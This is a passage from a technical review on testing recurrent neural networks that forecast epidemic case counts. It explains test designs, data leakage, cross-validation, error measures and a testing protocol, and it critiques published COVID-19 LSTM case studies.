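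Most networks trained on short epidemic series would not reach a second descent, because researchers stop training early or add a penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) states that double descent is not expected with early stopping and the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent. It also cautions that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models. A 50-unit LSTM trained for only a few epochs may behave like a much smaller model, so its 10,451 parameters do not prove that it has overfitted.

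Having more parameters than data points is therefore not enough to show that a network will overfit, but training on a single wave is still a problem, because adding parameters cannot provide information about a second peak or a future variant. Ben Taieb and Taylor suggest training one pooled model on many regions, which can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. Pooling adds outbreaks as well as days of data, which brings a forecaster closer to the conditions under which large networks do well.

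## Test designs that reveal overfitting and test designs that hide it

To find out whether a network has overfitted, modellers have to score its forecasts on days it was not trained on, since a parameter count cannot show this. Small choices in that test can change the score enormously. A poor test can give an error of 0.3% for a model whose errors are three times those of the last-value baseline.

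### One forecaster, four scores

Suppose a country has one million cumulative cases and reports 30,000 new ones today. Daily cases have risen by 2,000 a day for the past ten days, and a network trained on that rise has learned only to add 2,000 to the previous day's count. Today is the peak, and over the next five days the country reports 29,000, 28,000, 27,000, 26,000 and 25,000 new cases. The network forecasts 32,000, 34,000, 36,000, 38,000 and 40,000, and the last-value baseline forecasts 30,000 every day.

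The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for both, which is calculated by dividing each absolute error by the true value and averaging the results. Each forecaster predicts the cumulative total by adding its daily forecasts to the last known total.

| What the modeller scores | Network | Last-value baseline |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per day, five-day forecast | 34% | 11% |
| Cumulative total, five-day forecast | 1.9% | 0.6% |
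| New cases per day, true count fed in every evening | 11% | 3.7% |
| Cumulative total, true count fed in every evening | 0.28% | 0.09% |

Every row scores the same rule, and in every row the network's error is three times the baseline's.

Cumulative totals make the error look small because a day's new cases are only about 3% of the total in the first section's example. The fair baseline repeats the last day's new cases rather than the last total. A "last-value" forecast that repeats the total of one million for all five days has a MAPE of 7.6%, which makes the network's 1.9% look four times better.

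In the last two rows, the network receives each day's true count before it forecasts the next, so its errors don't carry over into later forecasts. Its average error on daily cases falls from 9,000 to 3,000. This is a legitimate test of one-day forecasts, but it doesn't measure accuracy five days ahead.

### Tests on days the network already knows

Test designs differ in how closely they match real forecasting, where the future is unknown. The weakest design tests the network on its own training data. A poor fit suggests a bug or a network that is too small, but a good fit is no evidence that the network can forecast next week's cases. The rule in the example fits the ten days of rising cases perfectly.

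A random split is only slightly better. The modeller cuts the series into windows, shuffles them and sets some aside for testing. If a fifth of the 80 windows in the previous section's 100-day series go into the test set, about 96% of those 16 windows have at least one direct neighbour in the training set, whose targets include six of the seven days that the network must predict. The test therefore measures how well the network fills gaps in a curve after being trained on data from both sides of each gap, so a network that has memorised the curve will pass.

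*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of machine-sensor data, describes the same problem of near-duplicates on both sides of a random split. Its remedy is to divide the raw signal into contiguous chunks, assign whole chunks to training or testing, and then cut windows only within a chunk.

*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) compared cutting the data into windows before and after the train-test split, using a 64-unit LSTM that forecast daily temperature from 1,462 days of data. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, cutting the windows first lowered the apparent error by 3.7% to 20.5%, with the largest effect on forecasts three days ahead. In chronological splits, the effect never exceeded 5%. These figures are only a rough guide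 for case counts, because the study covers a single, strongly seasonal series. It is also inconsistent about the folds, since the methods section describes unshuffled ones but the discussion warns about shuffled ones.

### Tests on later days

A single hold-out test means training the model on the first part of the series and scoring it once on the last part. Because this preserves time order, it is a real forecasting test. But it gives only one forecast per step of the horizon (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*), and the errors may reflect whatever happened in that stretch.

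If the forecast in the example starts five days earlier, when cases stood at 20,000 and were still rising, the network's forecast is perfect and the last-value baseline misses by an average of 6,000 cases a day. From the peak, the network misses by 9,000 and the baseline by 3,000. Testing only one of these weeks would make the network look either flawless or useless. Averaged over both starting points, the network and the baseline each miss by 4,500 cases a day.

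A longer test period doesn't solve the problem, because a long horizon mixes forecasts of very different difficulty. Momentum matters most one day ahead, while trend and season may matter most at longer horizons.

Rolling-origin evaluation with retraining repeats the hold-out from many origins. At each one, the modeller trains on data up to that day and forecasts the next week. The training data can grow with each step (an expanding window) or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest days (a rolling window). Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir note that an expanding window suits short series. They also distinguish retraining the model at each origin from only feeding new data into the old one, which is common for machine-learning models because retraining takes a lot of computation. With 100 data points, retraining is quick, and skipping it would test an outdated model that nobody would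 use in a changing epidemic.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared 11 test designs on 62 real series. Each design estimated a model's error from the first 70% of a series, and the paper then checked the estimate against the model's actual error on the last 30%. Repeated hold-out, which tests at ten randomly chosen cut points and always trains on the past, gave the closest estimates on average. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the true error, whereas designs that keep the data in time order tended to overestimate it. On the 31 series that passed a test for stationarity, ordinary cross-validation ranked first. On the other 31 it was among the worst, and hold-out and repeated hold-out were the best. The journal version enlarged the set to 174 real series and also found repeated hold-out the most accurate on the non-stationary ones.

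Case counts are non-stationary, so these results favour testing in time order. The evidence is indirect, though, because the series typically had a few thousand half-hourly, hourly or daily values, the models forecast only the next value, and the main model was a rule-based regression system, not a neural network.

Even a rolling-origin test can be far too optimistic. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir warn that no way of dividing the past data will reveal the error from a sudden future change unlike any in the series. In an epidemic, the arrival of a new variant is an example of such a change.

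### Tests on the data as they stood

A rolling-origin test on today's version of the data still gives the network corrections that health agencies made later, which real forecasters didn't have. A stricter design, which Rodríguez and colleagues call simulated real-time forecasting, trains the model on the version of the data (the vintage) available at each forecast origin and scores it against the corrected data.

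*The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting* (Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna, 2021) turns this into a formal rule. The forecast for an origin $t_i$ must be $\mathcal{M}(D_i)$, where $D_i$ is the data as it looked on that date and $\mathcal{M}$ is a procedure that stays the same throughout. Changing the smoothing window counts as a new method, and the procedure may not switch models on a date that the modeller picked in hindsight. The EpiBench prototype stores a daily copy of the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 counts to supply $D_i$.

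Data corrections can greatly affect retrospective tests. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) compared forecasts that Google produced after the 2024/25 season, using corrected data, with those that the CDC ensemble had made in real time. Google's forecasts had their largest relative advantage in the states and weeks where the last available count later changed by a quarter or more. There, their weighted interval score, an error measure for forecasts with uncertainty ranges, was 31% lower than the ensemble's. The comparison does not show how much of this advantage came from better data and how much from a better model, but the CDC ensemble had clearly followed unreliable counts in some of these cases.

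The effect of data revisions also varies between diseases. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), real-time estimates of COVID-19 hospitalisations were higher than the end-of-season estimates in most rounds, probably because the data were revised many times. Influenza figures were revised at most once per date, and the two sets of estimates agreed better. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) trained its influenza model on each week's vintage and found essentially the same accuracy as with final data, although it had to use final values for some off-season weeks. Comparing the first published counts with the final ones shows whether vintages matter for a given series.

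In a real-time submission, the forecaster commits to a forecast before the outcome exists, so nothing can leak from the test period. This makes a team's record at a forecasting hub the best evidence that its operation works. The record is weaker evidence about a particular method, as Srivastava and colleagues argue, because teams change their models from week to week and adjust forecasts by hand. A rolling-origin test on data vintages is more informative about whether an LSTM beats ARIMA, since the modeller can run both methods from the same origins on the same data.

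### How the future leaks into the past

Leakage can spoil any retrospective design, including a rolling-origin one. Often it enters before any training starts, when the modeller prepares the data.

Networks usually receive counts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The small LSTM in the first section's worked example could not output more than 1.25 on its scale. Suppose daily cases peak at 1,000 in the training period and 5,000 in the test period. If the modeller divides by the training maximum, the forecasts cannot exceed 1,250 and the test reveals the limit. If the modeller divides by the maximum of the whole series, the forecasts can reach 6,250 and the test hides a weakness that will reappear in use. Taking logarithms is harmless because the formula does not depend on later data.

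A centred seven-day average replaces each count with the mean of that day, the three days before and the three days after. In the example, raw cases rise by 2,000 a day up to the peak, so the counts available at the forecast origin show no slowdown. The centred average rises by about 1,600, then 1,100, then 700 a day over the last three days before the origin. A network trained on this average predicts the peak because the average includes three days of future data. Averaging only the last seven days avoids this.

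Botz, Valderrama and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic ensemble model for short-term forecasting in pandemic situations*, kept the 140 training windows of their COVID-19 series separate from the evaluation windows, but they describe smoothing with a centred seven-day average before they describe the split. If they smoothed the whole series before splitting it, the smoothed values for the last three days of every training window included counts from after the window ended.

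Smoothing the target also makes the task easier, even without data leakage. Consecutive seven-day trailing averages share six days of counts, so a forecast that misses tomorrow's count by 14% misses tomorrow's average by only about 2%. Scores on smoothed and raw counts are therefore not comparable.

A modeller who cuts windows first and then splits them in date order creates a smaller leak. With a 7-day horizon, the targets of the last six training windows overlap the first test window's target week. The modeller can prevent this by leaving a gap, training only on windows whose target period ends by the forecast origin. Cross-validation needs a larger gap because it also trains on windows after the test block. The modeller must drop 20 windows on each side of the block so that training and test windows share no days. If the block holds 16 of the 80 windows and lies in the middle, only 24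 remain for training. *lassopack* (2019) describes a version of cross-validation that leaves out $h$ observations around each one held out. Cerqueira and colleagues note that removing many observations can leave the model underfitted.

A pooled model can learn about one region's future from another region's data. If the modeller trains on Italy up to June and tests on France in April, the Italian data already show how the European spring wave ended. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir note that this rarely happens in practice, where series usually end on the same date, but can easily happen in forecasting competitions, where they do not.

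### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

With 100 days of data, $k$-fold cross-validation is tempting because it uses all of them for both training and testing. It divides the examples into $k$ parts at random, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been used for testing once.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that standard $k$-fold cross-validation can be used for a purely autoregressive model, one that predicts a value only from earlier values of the same series, provided that its errors are uncorrelated. The intuition is that if a model has captured all the dependence between days, what remains of each target is noise that the other examples cannot help predict. In the paper's simulations, $k$-fold cross-validation compared favourably with a single hold-out. Flexible models often meet the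 condition because they include a good model as a special case, and *Forecasting* adds that the result holds especially for models that overfit.

Caceres and Hyndman built the check into a software function for neural-network autoregressions, which runs the cross-validation and then applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation left in the errors. If the test finds any at the 5% level, the model is underfitting, cross-validation may understate the true error, and the user should discard the result. In their example, they forecast a series of 114 yearly lynx counts by averaging 20 networks with 79 weights each. The networks pass the check, with a root mean squared error that averages 962 over five folds. The standard deviation across folds is 342, so the choice of fold alone can shift the score by about a third.

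Epidemic LSTMs meet only some of the conditions under which random cross-validation is valid. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir say that random folds usually do not suit recurrent networks, because the hidden state runs through the whole series and the folds leave gaps in it. This objection does not apply if the network starts from a blank state in every look-back window, as many epidemic models do, since its forecast then depends only on the last $L$ values. But the theory behind random cross-validation also assumes a stationary series, which case counts are not, and uncorrelated errors. Even a perfect model makes correlated errors when it forecasts seven days ahead, since an unexpected case count on Thursday affects every forecast whose target week includes that day.

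Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough even for stationary series. Write $\mu_i$ for the best possible forecast of day $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ for the part of that day's count that nobody could predict, and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ for the forecast from a model fitted without day $i$. The expected squared error in cross-validation, averaged over all days, is

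$$\sigma^2 + E\big[(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2\big] - 2\,E\big[\tilde\mu_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_i$. The middle term is what the modeller wants to compare between models. With independent data the last term is zero. In a time series, a surprise on day $i$ also changes the days after it, and those days are in the training data, so the fitted model carries traces of the surprise it is supposed to be blind to. The bias can differ between models and so change which one wins. It fades as the series grows, and Lusompa does not estimate how large it is at 100 observations. It vanishes for the very last observation, where all the training data come earlier, which is the situation a rolling-origin test creates at every step.

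Published advice conflicts on whether to use cross-validation for short series. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir recommend $k$-fold cross-validation, with allowance for non-stationarity and correlated errors, because the first steps of a rolling-origin test have little training data. Cerqueira and colleagues looked for this advantage in simulated series of 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect of length. For a single epidemic wave, non-stationarity seems a bigger danger than scarce training data. Cross-validation could still help choose between settings for a one-day model of growth rates, but a forecaster should not report its error as the error to expect next week.

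### Settings, learning curves and random seeds

Modellers usually try several look-back windows, network sizes and numbers of epochs. Choosing the combination that does best on the test period leaks information from that period into the model, even if no test value enters the training data. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their test errors differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10% of the average error. The best of them will look about 19% better than the average. Stopping training when the test error is lowest is the same mistake, because the number of epochs is also a setting.

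Nested selection keeps the test data out of tuning. At each forecast origin, the modeller chooses the settings on validation data from within the training period, refits the network and then forecasts the test week. Botz and colleagues did this for their LSTM and tree-based models, tuning each on an 80/20 split of every 70-day training window, refitting it and forecasting the next 14 days. The procedure may pick different settings at different origins, so the score measures the performance of the whole procedure, not of one network.

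Learning curves help to find the cause of a bad score. One kind plots the training and validation errors against the number of epochs. If the validation error rises while the training error keeps falling, the network has begun to overfit, although the validation error may fall again with more training. Another kind plots both errors against the amount of training data. A wide gap between them that narrows as data are added suggests overfitting, whereas two high errors close together suggest that the model is too simple or the series is hard to predict.

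In an epidemic, moving the forecast origin forward adds training data but also changes the phase of the outbreak, so a falling error may just mean that a quieter period has begun. Keeping the test week fixed and training on the last 40, 60 and 80 days before it avoids this problem. The older days may still make the forecasts worse if conditions have changed since.

Random starting weights are another source of luck in test results. Albelali and Ahmed repeated each run without fixing the random seed. The standard deviation between runs was mostly 1% to 4% of the error, but in two of their leak-free set-ups it reached 20% or more. They had four years of data, and networks trained on 100 days may well vary more. Ten or more seeds per network give a usable average, but reporting the best seed is another way of selecting on the test period. Additional seeds do not replace additional forecast origins,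 because they measure only the variation from training, and ten networks can give similar forecasts that all miss the same peak.

### Error measures and their traps

Let $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ be the error on day $t$, and let the test contain $n$ days. The root mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum e_t^2},$$

is in cases per day, so it cannot be compared between a large country and a small one, and a few bad days near the peak can dominate it. Squared errors reward forecasts of the mean and absolute errors reward forecasts of the median, which differ when large surprises are mostly upward.

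MAPE is easy to explain but biased towards low forecasts, because a forecast of zero is never off by more than 100%, while a forecast that is too high can be off by any percentage. It is undefined on days without cases and erratic on days with few. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir stress that a MAPE of 1% can only be judged against the score of a simple benchmark.

The label $r^2$ covers two different quantities. One is the squared correlation between forecasts and observations. In the example, the network's daily forecasts climb in a straight line while the observed counts fall in one, so the correlation is −1 and its square is a perfect 1. The other is

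$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum e_t^2}{\sum (y_t-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the test period. For the same forecasts it equals −48.5. Both kinds flatter forecasts of cumulative totals. On the total, the network's squared correlation is 0.997, because any two rising curves correlate.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error by the average day-to-day change in the training data:

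$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\sum |e_t|}{nD}, \qquad D = \frac{|y_2-y_1|+\cdots+|y_T-y_{T-1}|}{T-1},$$

where $T$ is the number of training days. A value below 1 means that the forecasts were better than one-day last-value forecasts were during training. That is an unfair standard for longer horizons: if the average change in training was 2,000, the last-value baseline itself scores 1.5 over the five days of the example. A quiet first month also shrinks the denominator and inflates every later score. It is simpler to divide the network's average error by the baseline's over the same test days. That ratio is 3 in the example, and a useful forecaster needs a ratio below 1.

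The weighted interval score (WIS) judges a forecast with its uncertainty. Suppose the forecast has a median $m$ and $K$ intervals, where interval $k$ runs from $l_k$ to $u_k$ and should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha_k$. Then

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}(u_k-l_k) + d_k\Big]\right),$$

where $d_k$ is how far the observation lies outside interval $k$, or zero if it lies inside. On the fifth day of the example, the truth is 25,000 and the network's forecast is 40,000. With an 80% interval from 36,000 to 44,000, the score is about 12,900. With an interval from 20,000 to 60,000, it is about 7,700, so the score rewards the forecaster for admitting uncertainty. Like RMSE, it is in cases, which lets large regions and peak weeks dominate an average.

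A single error measure is not enough to compare forecasting models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) scored six versions of a mechanistic influenza model on features such as the height and timing of the peak. Different error measures ranked the versions differently, even for the same feature, and no version was best on every feature and measure. Choosing the measure after seeing the results is therefore another form of selection.

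A plot of forecasts over the observed curve is even less reliable. One-day-ahead forecasts that repeat the last value are the observed curve shifted by a day. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the two curves, but the forecast error is the vertical gap.

### A protocol for about 100 daily counts

The steps below assume a 14-day look-back window and a 7-day horizon.

1. Before training anything, write down the target (new cases per day, not the cumulative total), the horizon and the error measure.
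2. If an archive of data vintages exists, train on the version from each origin and score against the latest version. Otherwise, say that the scores rest on corrected data and are probably too good.
3. Set six forecast origins a week apart, on days 58, 65, 72, 79, 86 and 93. The six forecasts cover days 59 to 100 once each. The first has 38 training examples and the last has 73.
4. At each origin, work out the scaling from the training data alone, and use trailing averages if any.
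5. Choose settings inside the training data, by forecasting the two weeks before the origin from origins 14 and 7 days earlier. At day 58 these inner tests have only 24 and 31 training examples, so compare about five settings, not fifty.
6. Refit with the chosen settings and ten random seeds, and average the ten forecasts. With three seeds in the inner tests, the whole protocol takes 240 short training runs.
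7. Forecast all seven days from the origin without feeding in any later true count.
8. Run the last-value baseline, the value from seven days earlier and a small ARIMA model through the same origins.
9. Test for leaks. Replace every count after the origin with an absurd number and repeat steps 4 to 7 with the same seeds. If any forecast changes, later data are reaching the model.
10. Divide the network's average absolute error by that of the best simple method, for each day of the horizon and each origin separately. Note whether cases were rising, falling or turning at each origin, and report the training error beside the test error.
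11. Treat a narrow win as a tie. If the network and the baseline were equally good and the weeks independent, the network would still win at least five of the six weeks 11% of the time, and all six 1.6% of the time.
12. Freeze the procedure and publish its forecasts from day 101 onwards, before the counts arrive.

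## Case studies: networks trained on one country's COVID-19 curve

Much of the published work on epidemic RNNs consists of case studies in which a team trains a network on one country's counts and reports its error, usually from a single hold-out. A study like this can show that a network can be trained on a few dozen days of data and follow the curve a little way beyond them, but one wave provides little evidence about the next. If the team also publishes a forecast before the outcome is known, readers can check it later.

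### Forecasting the end of the outbreak

In *Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks*, Chimmula and Zhang (2020) used confirmed cases up to March 31, 2020 to train and test an LSTM. Their Johns Hopkins series starts on January 22, so they had at most 70 days of data, and they note that consistent Canadian data only began in early February. To reduce noise, they applied a wavelet transform, which separates slow from fast fluctuations. They also added connections between the LSTM cell's input and output. They trained on the first 80% of the data, at most 56 days, and tested on the remaining 20%, at most 14 days.

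Chimmula and Zhang report an RMSE of 34.83 and an "accuracy" of 93.4% for short-term predictions, and 45.70 and 92.67% for long-term ones, without defining accuracy. If it means 100% minus the RMSE as a percentage of the average count, the average count works out to about 530 for the short-term predictions. That is close to the number of new cases Canada reported per day in late March, but their plot shows the cumulative total, which had passed 8,000 by March 31. It is therefore unclear whether the network missed daily cases by 7%, which would be good for that period, or a much larger total by 35 cases, which would be extraordinary. They state that their model did better than other forecasting models but give errors only for their own networks. Their other network, trained on Italian data to predict Canadian cases, had a higher short-term RMSE of 51.46.

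The paper was widely cited for its model's prediction that the outbreak in Canada would peak within two weeks and end around June 2020, with small clusters possibly lasting until December. The Canadian data contained no peak, so the network could not have learned from them how a wave ends. As cautions, Chimmula and Zhang recommended a follow-up study and compared the outbreak with the Spanish flu, which lasted two years.

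New cases in Canada peaked on May 2, according to Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2022) in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*, about two and a half weeks later than the forecast allowed if its window is counted from March 31. They still call the forecast "somewhat close" because new cases fell after the peak. Musulin, Baressi Šegota and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, consider the June date accurate for the first wave. However, Canada had counted 122,392 cases by August 17, about 14 times the total at the end of March, and *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data* reported no sign that the pandemic would end soon.

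The defence is partly fair, since Canada did have a quieter summer. But the paper forecast the end of the outbreak, not a lull, and a June date was easy to arrive at in spring 2020. Zhao and colleagues fitted a three-parameter growth curve to the US total and forecast an end on June 30, with 1.3 million infections and 77,000 deaths. Chandra and colleagues report more than 3.5 million US cases and 139,000 deaths by mid-July, and *Optimizing COVID-19 vaccine distribution across the United States* reports 16.1 million cases and 298,266 deaths by December 14. Two quite different methods gave nearly the same date for neighbouring countries. The date was roughly right for Canada's first wave and badly wrong for the United States, so the Canadian result is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

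Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the epidemic's final size grew as they added data. The fitted curve ended at 970,000 cases with 82 days of data, 1.0 million with 88 days and 1.3 million with 98 days, so 16 more days raised the estimate by a third. They warned that a one-time forecast of the epidemic's size and end date might not be reliable.

*Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting*, a review by Kamalov, Rajab and colleagues (2022), describes another attempt to predict end dates, using an LSTM that first estimated the peak and then the decline. Trained on 61 days of New Zealand data to April 16, 2020, it predicted that new cases would almost vanish between April 25 and May 15, and New Zealand did record its first day without a new case in that window. New cases were already falling by mid-April, so the network only had to continue a decline that was in its training data. The same approach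 gave Australia a date between June 1 and July 5, but a second wave followed. The modellers argued that the forecast might have held if Australia had kept its restrictions. That may be true, but a forecast that applies only if policy never changes is nearly impossible to refute.

Other types of models also failed at long-range forecasting. Chandra and colleagues compared several early forecasts with what happened. An ARIMA model for Pakistan gave a 95% interval of 5,681 to 33,079 cases for the end of May 2020, but the country reported around 70,000. An ARIMA model for Saudi Arabia predicted 7,668 new cases on May 21, assuming no stringent precautions, but there were 2,532. An LSTM trained on 70 days of data had the same basic difficulty, with many more parameters to estimate.

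### Small errors over a few days

Forecasting a week or two ahead is a more reasonable aim, and most of the small errors in this literature come from such tests. These errors may not be small compared with those of a trivial method.

Zhao and colleagues compared a network of four LSTM cells and an output layer with a fitted curve. They measured error as the RMSE divided by the average true count in the same period. In two tests on the cumulative US total, the network's errors were 1% and 5%, and the fitted curve's were 4% and 8%. Because all four errors were below 10%, Zhao and colleagues concluded that LSTMs "do not show advantage over curve fitting" for short-term forecasts.

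The comparison favoured the network, which made only one-day forecasts, each from the true total of the day before, while the curve had to extrapolate nine or ten days beyond its training data. In mid-April 2020 the United States was adding about 30,000 cases a day to a total of about 700,000, so repeating the previous day's total would have given an error of about 4%. Assuming that each day's increase equalled the previous day's would have reduced the error to around half a percent. The verdict of "no advantage" is therefore generous, because an error of 1% to 5% on this task is no evidence that the network could forecast.

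Zhao and colleagues also tried ten simplified LSTMs, whose errors on the test days ranged from 1% to 6%. The best one fixed the forget gate at 0.96 and the input and output gates at 1, so only the candidate and the output layer needed training. With four cells, that leaves 29 parameters, against about 101 in the standard network. The gates may have been useless on such a short series, but this was the best of eleven networks on a handful of test days, and the ranking could easily change in another week.

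In one of the tests, the standard network's error was 8% on the training data and 1% on the test data. Most of the difference comes from dividing each error by the average count for its period. The US total was on average about ten times as large during the test days as during the training period, so the two errors are roughly the same number of cases. These percentages therefore don't measure the generalisation gap, and they neither rule out overfitting nor support the paper's suggestion that curve fitting did better because the RNN overfitted.

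*Recurrent Neural Network and Reinforcement Learning Model for COVID-19 Prediction* reports that Arora and colleagues applied deep (stacked), convolutional and bidirectional LSTMs to 32 Indian states and union territories. They kept the type with the lowest error, which was about 3% for daily and 8% for weekly predictions, according to Ghafouri-Fard, Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues (2021) in *Application of machine learning in the prediction of COVID-19 daily new cases*. Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues describe the target as new cases, but the first paper describes it as the number of positive cases, which could mean the running total. An error of 3% would be remarkable for a state's new cases but easy to achieve on a running total.

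Arora and colleagues used their results to find hot spots by sorting the states into zones based on the number of cases and their daily growth. This is a sensible use of a short-term forecast because it mostly requires ranking the states correctly and can tolerate a fair amount of error in each state's forecast.

Zeroual and colleagues compared five networks on data from six countries (Italy, Spain, France, China, Australia and the United States): a plain RNN, an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, a GRU and a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs an output from them, and in its basic form it is not recurrent. The researchers trained the networks on data up to June 1, 2020, and tested them on the following days up to June 17. They concluded that the autoencoder was the most accurate.

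Peterson found in *An Analysis of "Deep Learning Methods for Forecasting COVID-19 Time-Series Data"* that the published results are hard to check. For Italy, most of the average errors in the results table are about a million cases, although the country's total was far below that. The table also gives the GRU an RMSE of 113,775 and a mean absolute error of 1,130,957, which is impossible because the RMSE can never be smaller than the mean absolute error.

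Most of these oddities disappear if software dropped the decimal points and then added thousands separators. The LSTM's mean absolute error for Italy, printed as 1,046,257, becomes 10,462.57, and its percentage error, printed as 4,452, becomes 4.452%. Dividing the absolute error by the percentage error gives about 235,000, which was Italy's cumulative case total in June 2020. The GRU's two errors become 11,377.5 and 11,309.57, which puts them in the right order.

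On this reading, the autoencoder had the lowest percentage error in five of the six countries. In the United States its error was 2%, while the errors of the four recurrent networks ranged from 21% to 58%. In Italy it had the highest error of the five networks, 5.9%, compared with 4.4% to 4.8% for the recurrent networks. But Italy was adding only about 300 cases a day by then, so repeating the June 1 total for the whole test period would have given an error of about 1%, lower than that of any of the five networks. The United States was adding more than 20,000 cases a day, and the same forecast would have had an error of about 9% there, higher than the autoencoder's but lower than that of any recurrent network.

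The plots don't fully match the repaired table, so some doubt remains. Peterson estimates from the plot that the errors for Italy were roughly 2,500 cases for the recurrent networks and about 10,000 for the autoencoder. If the plot is right, the recurrent networks only tied with the repeated total.

Zeroual and colleagues also relied on explained variance, $1-\mathrm{Var}(y-\hat{y})/\mathrm{Var}(y)$, where the autoencoder scored 0.95 for Italy and the other models about 0.2 to 0.3. This measure ignores any constant error, so a forecast that is 10,000 cases too high every day gets a perfect 1. The autoencoder's high score reflects how well it matched the slope of the curve, which is useful, but a hospital planner would also want the right level.

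### Choosing the settings and the split

Pal, Sekh and colleagues (2020) named the small dataset as one of their main difficulties in *Neural Network Based Country Wise Risk Prediction of COVID-19*. They responded by designing a separate shallow LSTM for each of 180 countries. The data covered the 194 days from January 22 to August 2, 2020, and they set aside the last 25 days.

For each country, Pal and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings, with 1 to 20 layers, 1 to 200 cells per layer, and various learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and activation functions. They chose the combinations by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier attempts to pick the next one. They trained each network on the first 169 days, scored it on the last 25, and stopped training once the error on those 25 days had not improved for 100 epochs. They then used the same 25 days as the test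 set.

The search chose settings by their error on the test period, trying 300 per country. Averaged over countries, the RMSE for active cases was 2,605 for a GRU without the search, 1,275 for a GRU with it, and about 1,100 for the proposed LSTM. Tuning halved the error, while switching from a GRU to an LSTM made a much smaller difference. Some of the gain from tuning must be real, because the settings varied widely in quality, but how much is unknown without a test on days after August 2.

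The LSTMs' advantage over simpler methods was uneven. Lasso regression, a linear method whose penalty sets many weights to zero, had an RMSE of 1,906 for cases, but it had to use a single model for all countries, while each country had its own LSTM. For recoveries, the RMSE was 333 for lasso and 329 for the LSTM. The comparisons did not include a last-value baseline.

Most of the chosen networks had only a few layers and units, but the one for the United States had three layers of 171 cells. With one input per day, that comes to about 588,000 parameters, or roughly 3,500 for every training day, and the search had set its dropout to zero. The small size of a typical network in the study is some evidence that smaller networks work better on short series, but the US network shows that a search guided by 25 days of data can also pick a very large one.

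Pal and colleagues used the forecasts to classify countries as high-risk, medium-risk or recovering. These classes matched those derived from the actual trend 77.6% of the time. Adding weather data to the inputs hardly changed the accuracy.

Chandra and colleagues had more data than anyone discussed so far. Their series of daily new cases ran from April 15, 2020 to September 27, 2021 and included both of India's big waves up to that time. They compared a standard LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the input window forwards and backwards, and an encoder–decoder LSTM, which compresses the window into a hidden state and then generates the forecasts from it. Each forecast covered the next four steps. They trained every network 30 times from different starting weights and reported the average, which is more than most case studies do.

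They also tried two ways of splitting the data. The chronological split used the first 396 days, up to May 15, 2021, for training and the remaining 135 for testing. For the random split, they shuffled the examples and set aside a test set of the same size. The table gives the average RMSE, in cases per day, for networks given only the region's own counts.

| Network | India, random | India, chronological | Delhi, random | Delhi, chronological | Maharashtra, random | Maharashtra, chronological |
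|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 19,734 | 35,540 | 1,568 | 266 | 4,762 | 1,925 |
| Bidirectional | 21,058 | 37,948 | 1,628 | 242 | 4,653 | 1,748 |
| Encoder–decoder | 10,732 | 62,595 | 825 | 435 | 2,365 | 1,594 |

For India as a whole, the encoder–decoder was the best network under the random split and the worst under the chronological one, where its error was almost six times as large. Its RMSE in the chronological test was 62,595, nearly as large as the average of about 67,000 new cases a day that India reported during that test period. The network probably did well under the random split because it could fill gaps in the curve.

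In Delhi and Maharashtra, by contrast, the errors are smaller with the chronological split than with the random one. This is probably because the chronological test began after the second wave had peaked in both places and covered mostly low counts, whereas a random test set includes days from the peaks. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of shuffling.

Chandra and colleagues concluded that the encoder–decoder with the random split generally gave the best test performance. They also inferred that data from other states added little, because networks that used them could not beat that encoder–decoder. Under the chronological split, however, using other states' data had large effects, lowering the errors for India to between 9,271 and 15,250 and raising those for Delhi to between 801 and 2,021. The study compared only LSTM variants, with no ARIMA model or last-value baseline, so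 it is unknown whether even the best of these figures is good.

The counts were divided by the maximum of the whole series, which normally leaks information from the test period into training. This probably did no harm here, because India's highest count, about 400,000 on May 7, 2021, fell within the training period.

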